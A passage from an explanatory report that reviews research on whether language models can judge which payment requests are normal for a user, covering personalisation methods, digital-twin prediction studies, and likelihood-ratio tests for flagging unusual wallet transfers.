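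A poor result from surprisal therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. A developer might recover more of it from the activations, which are accessible in an open model on the user's own computer but usually not in one that a company offers through an online service. The developer would also need examples labelled with the right distinction. These researchers looked for the difference between possible and impossible events, but every version of the savings transfer is possible. None of them looked for a direction that separates wanted payments from unwanted ones.

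### Asking for a judgement

A developer can also ask the model the question in words. This has an advantage for post-trained models, because Nguyen and colleagues found that these models' probabilities are often a poor guide to how divided people are.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related fault in models post-trained to follow instructions. These models can describe how answers are spread across a population, but when they answer repeatedly as members of that population, their answers don't follow the spread they described. The paper traces the fault to the models' token probabilities and links it to post-training. Asking such a model "What share of people would make this transfer?" may therefore be a better way to measure how common the transfer is than using the probability of "yes". However, the paper studies survey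 answers and doesn't test whether models can judge how plausible an event is.

None of the four event studies settles the matter either. Michaelov and colleagues used base models because they wanted to know what influences a model's predictions, not how well it answers questions. If asked, a current assistant would very probably say that a medication can't discover a cure. But the models that recommended walking to the car wash had also been asked directly. For payments, the sensible course is to try both methods on the same legitimate and fraudulent requests and compare their miss rates at the same false alarm rate.

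The wording of the question also matters. "Is this transfer normal?" is a poor choice because people use "normal" in two senses at once.

### Frequent and proper

"Normal" can mean frequent (the statistical sense) or proper (the prescriptive sense). In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2016) tested whether people keep the two apart. They split 92 people into three groups and asked about 20 amounts, such as how much television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and the third gave the "normal" amount.

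On average, people called about three hours of television a day normal, although they estimated the actual average at four. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount lay between the estimated average and the ideal, about twice as many as chance would produce. The estimated average had roughly twice the weight of the ideal in predicting what people called normal. It explained 93% of the variation on its own, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. Judgements of what is normal are therefore mostly statistical but partly moral, at least for these questions, which Bear and Knobe chose because they expected averages and ideals to differ.

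Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, looked for the same tilt in GPT-4. They asked it in separate conversations for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind. They measured how far this last number, the sample, moved from the average towards the ideal:

shift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|

The shift is 0 when the sample equals the average and 1 when it equals the ideal. For daily television, with the model set to give its most probable answer, the average was 3.5 hours, the ideal was 2 hours and the sample was 2.5 hours. The shift is therefore (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2), or about 0.67.

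GPT-4's sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 topics, which the researchers count as statistically significant. The individual answers make this much less convincing. The sample was 3.7 for calories eaten in a day and 3.2 for hours of sleep, and 25 of the 36 samples lay between 2 and 4. Since the ideal was zero for about half the topics (lies told, parking tickets and so on), a small number often counts as a move towards it. A program that always answered "3" would have landed on the ideal side in 26 topics, two more than GPT-4.

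A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, centred on 45. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy, and people who did more of it got better grades. In another, people who did more got worse grades, and a third version had no grades. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave roughly the right figure in every version. When asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers moved towards whatever the prompt had called good. Only the value judgements differed between the versions, so this is better evidence that a model's spontaneous answers reflect both what is common and what is approved of. GPT-4's ideals also did not track people's ideals across the topics tested, so a model may tilt its answers towards values that its user doesn't share.

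A wallet's developers have to decide which sense of "normal" they want, because the two senses give different results for the same payments.

| Request | Frequent for this user? | Proper or prudent? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit on a house | No | Yes | Yes |
| Savings sent on a fake bank's instructions | No | No | No |
| Weekly stake at an online casino | Yes | Many would say no | Yes |
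| Renewal of a forgotten subscription | Yes | Yes | No |

A check that measures frequency flags both the house deposit and the fraud. One that measures propriety can tell them apart if it has the right information, but it may also hold up the casino payment every week, which an adult user could fairly resent. Neither check catches the subscription. If developers don't know which of the two their check measures, they can't tell whether a flag means "you rarely do this" or "people shouldn't do this", and the user needs a different warning in each case.

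Surprisal mostly reflects how often something appears in text, which can differ from how often it happens. The social-norm ratings that GPT-4.5 predicted so well were about how people should behave. A model's success on one kind of measure is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on the other.

### The reasonable person

American courts often judge conduct by asking what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. Rane (2024), in *Position*, argues that AI researchers should make this standard an explicit goal for models. The standard prescribes how people should act rather than describing how the average person does. Rane notes that an average person may occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable person would not take that risk.

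Rane also distinguishes rules, such as a ban on driving above 25 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving too fast for the weather. A wallet could have a rule that limits transfers to new addresses, or a standard that holds back any transfer a reasonable person in the user's position would not make. A buyer who has confirmed the solicitor's account details by phone meets this standard. Someone who empties their savings because a stranger rang probably doesn't, but the model can detect this only if its input includes the call. Reasonable people also fall for convincing frauds, so a transfer can meet the standard even if the user doesn't want the result.

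The standard fits less well where courts use it to interpret words. In a 1907 case that Rane describes, an employee named Embry threatened to leave unless his contract was renewed. The company's president told him to "go ahead, you're all right", and later said he had never meant to renew it. The court held the company to the renewal because a reasonable listener would have taken the president's words as a promise. This rule protects people who rely on what others say. In a wallet, the same rule would hold users to what they typed, but Buterin wants to protect them when that differs from what they meant.

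Another of Rane's cases suggests a better approach for ambiguous requests. In 1864 an English court declined to enforce a contract for cotton arriving on a ship called Peerless, because two ships had that name and each side had a different one in mind. A wallet that finds two plausible addresses for "Bob" should likewise hold the payment and ask the user which one they meant.

Rane proposes a goal and reports no experiment. She writes that models may already have the building blocks for this kind of judgement, but that researchers won't know until they test for it. The same standard also applies to nearly everyone. A trader who sends large sums to unfamiliar wallets every week might fail it every time, even though the transfers are intended and ordinary for that trader.

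## How is a model fitted to one person, and how well does it predict them?

A check needs information about the trader to let their weekly transfers through. A developer can put that information in the prompt or train it into the model's weights. Most studies of how well models predict individuals have used prompts, so they test Buterin's claim about fine-tuned models only indirectly.

### Putting a person's records in the prompt

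The simplest method is to put everything the person has written, and records of what they have done, into the model's prompt. This needs no training, and the model can use new information immediately. For example, it can use a message from their solicitor that arrives at nine to help judge a payment at ten.

Space in the prompt is the main limit. Branwen points out in *Guardian Angels* that even a prompt of millions of tokens can't hold a lifetime of emails, calendar entries and books. Long prompts also slow the model down and tend to make its answers worse, according to earlier work reviewed by Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*.

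Developers therefore often use retrieval, in which a program searches the records for those most like the current request and adds only the best few to the prompt. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compares several methods of personalisation and tests retrieval with one, two and four records, chosen by matching words. A search for "solicitor" would find the messages about the house but probably miss a note from last spring that says "always ring me before moving anything big", because the note shares no words with the payment request.

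A model can also condense the records into a written profile, such as "trades weekly, mostly through two exchanges, never lends money". The profile is short, and the user can read and correct it, but anything it leaves out is lost. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites one project in which summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy and another in which a summary of survey answers did worse than the full set of answers.

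Prompting may also fail to change a model's habits. Branwen says that putting 100,000 tokens of his writing in the prompt doesn't make a chatbot write like him. He thinks this is because a prompt mostly helps a model find a pattern it has already learned, so examples help little if training never covered anything similar.

### Training a small set of weights

Developers who want to change the weights usually train a LoRA adapter (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

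W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Each training example pairs an input with the person's actual response, such as a product description with the rating they gave it. The program measures how improbable each response is under the model, adjusts A and B to make it more probable, and repeats. An adapter can learn habits that recur in the data, such as favourite phrases or a tendency to give low ratings. With only a few examples, it may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. It also can't learn about decisions that never appear in the data.

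Much of what an adapter learns isn't specific to its user. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, identified directions of change in the adapters of one group of users and measured how much of the change in other users' adapters those directions accounted for. Measured by squared size, 32 directions (0.8% of those available) accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions. Larger changes aren't necessarily more important, so the rest could still contain most of what makes a person distinctive.

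Sui and colleagues used this finding to build a system that learns shared components from many users. It uses a new user's history to choose which components to combine, then trains only eight numbers for that user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters they tested. The system beat those adapters and seven other baselines on all 12 measures across six tasks, which included predicting ratings and generating text. For a wallet, this would let the model use what it has learned from similar people when someone has a short payment history. But the less the model learns from the individual, the more its estimate of what is normal for them depends on those other people.

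Training even a small adapter takes much more memory than running the model, which is a problem if the user's data should stay on their phone, because the training then has to happen there. Augenstein and colleagues avoid training on the phone with a hypernetwork, a second network that reads examples of a user's writing and outputs a complete adapter. They train the hypernetwork once, on examples from many users, and the phone only has to run it. In their tests on longer writing tasks, the generated adapters matched or outperformed both prompting and individually trained adapters.

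### Training all the weights, once or continually

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It lets the model change the most, but it also takes the most memory and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities. A model trained only on the trader's chat logs might get worse at following instructions, or lose some of the general knowledge it needs to recognise a scam. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes a small share of general text into the new data. Branwen thinks replay and larger models, which have more spare capacity, have largely solved the problem.

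Branwen is less confident that fine-tuned models can use what they have learned. A model trained on the sentence "My solicitor is Ana Ruiz" may fail to answer "Who is Ana Ruiz?", although it would answer easily if the sentence were in its prompt. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Branwen suspects that training stores a fact in a way that lets only certain wordings retrieve it. Training on paraphrases and on questions the model generates for itself narrows the gap, because more wordings can then retrieve the same fact.

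A model can also go on learning after the initial training. In dynamic evaluation, a technique from the 2010s that Branwen wants to revive, the program takes a small training step on each new text:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η × ∇ log P(xₜ | θₜ)

In this formula, θₜ is the model's current weights, xₜ is the latest text, and ∇ marks the direction of change that raises the text's probability fastest. The step size, η, has to be large enough to keep the model up to date but small enough that one unusual week doesn't overwrite years of habit. Branwen expects the technique to help most when a person differs greatly from the model's original training data. The technique also makes whatever the user has just done look more normal. This includes a payment they were tricked into, unless someone removes it from the data.

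### Imitating how someone writes

Writing style is the easiest target to study because researchers have plenty of examples. For *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues used texts by 400 ordinary writers. They prompted six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, without fine-tuning them. Each prompt included five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for that text in the person's style. A separate program, trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author, then compared each result with the original. As a baseline, the researchers gave four of the models the same request without the samples.

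| Type of text | Judged to be by the same author, with five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the program also accepted over 90% of the articles written without any samples. It probably identified the journalists by their subject matter. The samples helped more with emails and roughly doubled the score for blogs, but the program still rejected most of the imitation blog posts. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference.

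Newer models did no better in a harder test. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent. For each reviewer, the models were given three reviews and asked to write one about a different type of product. A program represented each text's style as a list of numbers. An imitation succeeded if its numbers were about as close to those for the person's real reviews as the numbers for two reviews by the same author usually are to each other.

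Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in fewer than 3% of their attempts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5%, but largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. When the researchers compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found only 58 exact matches.

Fine-tuning on a large body of work gave much better results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by writers from leading creative writing programmes. Readers saw two passages of up to 450 words, without knowing who had written them, and chose the one closer to the author's style. When the models were only prompted, readers from such programmes strongly preferred the human imitations.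 The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, readers from the programmes chose the AI passage 74% of the time, and general readers 80%.

The study compared the models' imitations with another person's imitation, not with the author's own writing, so it shows that the models imitated well but not that anyone would mistake the result for the original. The authors were also famous, and the models had probably been trained on their books and on articles about them before fine-tuning. However, the models didn't imitate authors with more published work any better, so an ordinary user may not need to supply several novels' worth of writing.

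An ordinary user may still have too little text for fine-tuning. *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) compared models prompted with a written profile of each author against models fine-tuned on about seven texts per author. The prompted models often won more than 90% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, because the judge was another language model and, in the main results, its instructions included the same profiles. Several of the prompted models were also much stronger than the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

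Branwen's impression that GPT-3 understood him better than GPT-5.5 Pro fits part of this evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that an AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the assistant's usual manner. Branwen blames that manner on post-training. But his comparison doesn't show that personal training works, since nobody had fine-tuned either model on him.

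A model could reproduce every quirk of the trader's emails and still fail to predict which wallets the trader would pay. Researchers have separately tested predictions of what people think and do.

### Predicting what someone thinks

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) is the most detailed study of attitudes. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about each person, excluding the answer being predicted, and asked it to predict their answers to 150 of the questions.

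They also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the other participants' data, including their answers to the same questions. Information about the person being predicted appears only in the prompt, so this is not a personal model.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, demographics only | 60.4% |
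| Claude Opus 5.5, interview only | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey, not fine-tuned | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, demographics, fine-tuned on other participants | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details such as age, gender and politics made the model's predictions only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview made them ten points more accurate, so the model had learned something about the individual. Most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, with accuracy falling from 69.4% to 67.1%.

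Another comparison also tests whether the model predicts the individual rather than the group. Given only demographics, the model agreed with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

Fine-tuning on other people's answers helped only when the model also had detailed information about the person. A conventional statistical method that used demographics and other survey answers, with no language model, reached 72.6%, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5. However, this method needs other people's answers to the question it is predicting.

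Reports of such studies often quote a higher figure. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains the calculation, which divides the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / accuracy of the person's retest

An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported 85% on this measure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not the share of answers the simulation got right, and that simulations using only demographics scored about 70%. In the updated study, the best prompted simulation would score 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75% without knowing anything about anyone. A more useful calculation starts from that baseline:

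(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

The prompted simulation therefore covered about two-thirds of the distance between the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

### The large test of digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a model set up to answer as one particular person would. Twin-2K-500, a widely used dataset for building digital twins, contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins predicted answers they had not been given with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency when asked the same questions again.

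A much broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They compared each person's answers with those of a digital twin, which was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers.

The researchers used two measures. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is off by one point scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The other measure is the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that did.

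| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than models using demographics, but they were better at ranking people. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model using demographics might predict 3 for both. Their full twins might predict 3 and 5, which is also one point off for each person but puts them in the right order.

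The ranking matters for a wallet because the check has to recognise that a given transfer is more normal for the trader than for the retired teacher. But with a correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The twins also differed from one another less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

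The researchers tried several other set-ups, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1 set to give its most probable answer, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur, a model trained on many people's choices in psychology experiments, did worse. Using a summary about a tenth as long as the full answers worked about as well as using the full answers. None of these tests used a model trained on one person.

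The two projects probably disagree mainly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that often had little to do with anything in the twins' data. Deciding whether to move one's savings also has little to do with most of what people write down, so Peng and colleagues' lower figures may be the better guide for a wallet.

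*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using personality questionnaires. Models read a person's writing and predicted that person's answers. Many achieved a low average error by staying close to what most people say. Only a few combinations of model and trait, mostly with GPT-4, showed convincing signs that the model had captured the individual. A model can therefore have a low average error and still miss the unusual people for whom a personal check would be most useful.

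Peng and colleagues' twins also erred in consistent directions. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They showed more factual knowledge than the real people and often made more rational choices, and the researchers saw signs that they gave more socially acceptable answers. Such a twin would judge the weekly casino stake poorly, because it might treat the user's ordinary vices as out of character. Park and colleagues found smaller differences between groups. With the interview and survey, their simulations' accuracy varied by education and income no more than the participants' own consistency did.

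### Predicting what someone does

Park and colleagues' participants also played five games for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. These choices resemble payments more than survey answers do, but the personal information didn't help predict them. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
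| Claude Opus 5.5, demographics only | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey, fine-tuned on other participants | 0.24 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The fine-tuned model learned what the group tends to do and gave nearly everyone the same answer. It still looks better because a well-chosen single answer can beat the group's average on this measure. Each person was fairly consistent, so there was something about the individual to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when money is at stake.

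Perhaps records of behaviour would work better than interviews. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a model trained on one person's actions. The researchers used screenshots from the phones of 20 people, taken over four weeks in 2021. A model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, from games and messages to shopping and banking. For each person, the researchers trained a separate model on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. It had to predict the next eight actions from the previous 16.

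The LongNAP system combines training with retrieval. It writes a note about what the user seems to be doing, uses the note to search its earlier notes about that user, and then predicts what the user will do next. Gemini 3.0 Flash scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the user actually did. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the kinds of notes and predictions that scored well become more likely.

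| Model | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted with recent actions | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted with recent actions and retrieved records | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning on the user's actions | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LongNAP | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Prompted with recent actions | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Prompted with recent actions and retrieved records | 0.27 |

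Ordinary fine-tuning is the closest of these methods to what Buterin describes, and it barely helped. The fine-tuned model had trained on about 9,000 of the user's actions, but it did worse than a stronger generic model given only the last 16. Shaikh and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to do poorly because, they argue, patterns stored in weights often fail to transfer to new situations, and many useful details, such as a new appointment, appear in the data only once.

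LongNAP's lead is good evidence that training on one person can improve predictions of what they do, but the scoring favours it. LongNAP was trained to score well with the same Gemini judge that later graded it, and the other methods weren't. As a check, two of the researchers compared the predictions themselves. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, Gemini with retrieved records won 58.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning won 29.5%.

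The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a different user, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on the person being predicted. Another experiment gives a partial answer. When the researchers trained LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, its lead over the best Gemini method shrank from 39% to 13%, even though it could still search the new users' own records. They suspect that weights trained on the individual account for much of the difference. Some people were also easy to predict. For two of the 20, Gemini scored about 0.4 from their recent actions alone, higher than LongNAP's average.

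LongNAP's predictions mostly matched what the user did next in 17% of cases, and in 26% of the cases where it was most confident. The task was hard because the model had to name the right actions out of thousands of possibilities. A wallet's task is easier, because it is given the request and only has to judge whether it suits the user. A model that can't predict that the trader will pay a new wallet this afternoon may still recognise the payment as typical when it is requested.

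The time span is a greater obstacle. Each action in the data lasted about 15 seconds, so LongNAP predicted roughly the next two minutes of phone use. Two weeks of training data contain thousands of examples of someone scrolling, replying and switching between apps, but probably no examples of major decisions such as buying a house.

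## How can two models be turned into a test for unusual requests?

The crypto news site ForkLog describes the language model in Buterin's plan as an additional filter on the user's intentions. The simplest filter would flag any request that the personal model rates as improbable, but it would stop too many legitimate requests. Comparing the personal model with the generic one works better, at least against some threats.

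### Why surprisal alone flags too much

Suppose a personal model gives a house purchase a probability of 10⁻⁹. The purchase's surprisal is then −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7 nats (30 bits). However accurate the model is, a threshold that catches rare frauds would probably also flag this purchase and the user's first payment to a funeral director.

Surprisal can also miss requests that come from someone else. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) distinguish between detecting an outlier and detecting something from a different source. Low probability is reasonable evidence of an outlier, but a different source may produce very ordinary things. For example, a trader's payments might range from £5 to £50,000, while a thief with access to the account always takes an amount close to the trader's average. The thief's payments would then have lower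 surprisal under the personal model, on average, than the trader's own. Zhang and Wischik show the same effect with a narrow bell curve inside a wide one.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) also argue, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, that even a perfect model can't identify anomalies without further assumptions. For continuous quantities, a model outputs a density, which is a probability per unit of measurement. Recording payments as logarithms of pounds instead of pounds changes the densities, and can change which payment looks least likely. Language models assign probabilities to separate tokens, so the argument doesn't apply exactly, but rewording a request similarly changes its surprisal.

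### The two-model score

A more useful measure is how much more a request resembles other people's requests than this user's. For a request x in context c:

score(x | c) = ln P_generic(x | c) − ln P_personal(x | c)

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the request's probability under the generic model divided by its probability under the personal one. It equals the request's surprisal under the personal model minus its surprisal under the generic model. The score is positive when the request is more typical of people in general than of this user, and negative when the reverse is true. The probabilities in the table are invented.

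| Request | P_generic | P_personal | Surprisal under the personal model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher moves savings to a crypto exchange | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| Retired teacher buys a house | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 0 |
| Trader pays a new wallet | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | −11.5 |

The score separates the teacher's two requests, which surprisal can't do. The exchange transfer is 1,000 times more probable for people in general than for the teacher, so it scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The house purchase is equally rare for both, so it scores 0.

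The subtraction also removes surprisal that has nothing to do with the user. A new Ethereum address, for example, adds roughly 160 bits under both models, and these cancel. For this to work, the models should share a base model and receive the same context. If only the personal model had the solicitor's emails, the score for the house purchase would partly measure the effect of those emails instead of the user's habits.

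The score adds up logarithms token by token, so a program can also show which part of a request raised it. The program could then flag the recipient, but not the amount, as unusual for this user.

The score has its own weaknesses. Few people ever send all their savings to an unknown address, so a theft of this kind might have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under both models and score 0, like the house purchase. The score also rises when a user starts doing something common among other people. A new parent's first nursery payment could easily score 6.9.

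### When the ratio is the best possible test

The main argument for using a ratio is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. Suppose a request came either from a distribution P₀, which describes the user, or from another known distribution, P₁. The test flags the request when

P₁(x) / P₀(x) > threshold

By the lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate. Flagging a particular request x adds P₀(x) to the false alarm rate and P₁(x) to the share of requests caught from the other source. For a given false alarm rate, a test therefore catches the most by flagging the requests with the highest ratio of P₁(x) to P₀(x).

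The result depends on choosing the right P₁. Zhang and Wischik point out that using one model's probability alone treats P₁ as a constant, so that every possible text is equally likely. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare this assumption to a monkey typing at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. A check based on surprisal is therefore best at detecting randomly typed text.

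The two-model score replaces the monkey with a person drawn from the general population. If both models are accurate, it is the best test for detecting a relative who uses the user's unlocked tablet to do their own shopping, or a system that mixes up two customers' instructions. It is less suited to detecting a thief, because people in general rarely try to empty someone else's account, and even less suited to detecting an attacker who imitates the user.

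The score isn't designed for the user's own mistakes either. The test that would suit them is

P(x | unwanted, c) / P(x | wanted, c)

The two-model score uses the generic model for the numerator and the personal model for the denominator. But other people want most of the requests they make, and a personal model learns from everything the user has done, including mistakes. The score may also miss the fake bank call, since the victim's request won't necessarily look more like other people's requests than like the victim's own.

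A developer with examples of fraud could fine-tune the generic model on them to get a better P₁. The test would then come closer to detecting whether a request is unwanted, but only for kinds of fraud that resemble the examples.

### Earlier uses of likelihood ratios

Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a program could detect unfamiliar inputs by choosing between two distributions, and suggested using a constant for the unknown one. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this can fail badly. They trained a model on pictures of clothes and tested whether low probability would reveal pictures of handwritten digits. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, but the model's probabilities gave 0.089, which means they ranked about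 91% of pairs the wrong way round. The digit pictures got high probabilities because they contained more black background, which is easy to predict.

The researchers then trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the clothes pictures. It learned the background but little about the clothes, so dividing the first model's probability by the second's largely cancelled the background. AUROC rose to 0.994. For DNA from newly discovered types of bacteria, it rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755.

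Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using the same ratio as the two-model score. They compared Llama 2 with copies fine-tuned on particular kinds of text. In one test, the familiar texts were five kinds of request to a digital assistant, and the unfamiliar ones were weather questions and restaurant bookings. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar requests, the false alarm rate was 2.9% for the ratio and 39.1% for a single model's probability. The ratio did worse on CLINC150, a collection with 150 kinds of familiar request, where its false alarm rate was 38.4%.

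Their spam experiments show why the choice of P₁ matters. With a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio did much better than a single probability on one collection of emails, but much worse on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which don't look like ordinary language. A generic model therefore represents such spam poorly. When they fine-tuned the generic model on spam, the ratio separated spam from legitimate messages almost perfectly in both collections.

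The ratio also often did worse than guessing on short questions to specialised models. Having the fine-tuned model answer the question and then scoring the answer usually gave better results. Many payment requests are just as short, so the surrounding context may have to supply most of the information.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the ratio between the probabilities that a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version assign to an input among current ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found a related problem in programs that detect AI-written text. Many of them measure only how predictable the text is to a language model, and not how probable it would be if a person had written it, so they tend to flag formal human writing. Adding the second probability to complete the ratio removed this tendency, although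 none of the 56 deployed detectors that Smirnov compared was both fair to formal writers and good at catching text from unfamiliar AI models.

In all these studies, "familiar" refers to a type of material. A wallet needs a model of what is familiar for one person.

### One model for each author

The closest working precedent comes from authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote a text. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each candidate's writing. They then measured the perplexity of a disputed text under every copy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

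perplexity = exp(total surprisal / number of tokens)

The team assigned each text to the author whose model gave it the lowest perplexity. In each of five rounds, they trained the models on a random 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. The table compares the results with those of the strongest older method, a classifier based on short sequences in the text.

| Collection | Authors | Average texts per author | Average tokens per text | One model per author | Older classifier |
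|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 1,300 | 122 | 83.6% | 72.3% |
| News agency reports | 50 | 100 | 506 | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| Guardian articles | 13 | 34 | 1,052 | 94.5% | 100% |
| Film comments | 62 | 1,000 | 349 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

Random guessing would be right less than 8% of the time, so these results are good evidence that fine-tuning on one person's text teaches a model something specific to that person. But the new method's average of 88.1% was only about one point above the older classifier's, and accuracy varied widely between individuals. Among the news agency's writers, it ranged from 14% to 100%. A personal check could similarly be accurate on average but almost useless for some users.

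An individual word had much the same probability under every author's model, because all the models came from GPT-2. To find the words that pointed to one author, Huang and colleagues took each word's surprisal under that author's model and subtracted its average surprisal under the other authors' models. This is almost the same as the two-model score, with the other authors' models in place of the generic model.

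Nouns and verbs carried more information about the author than words such as "the" and "of". The models may therefore have recognised authors partly by what they wrote about, as well as by how they wrote. This would be a problem in a court case, where two people might write about the same subject, but a wallet's check should take account of what a person usually pays for.

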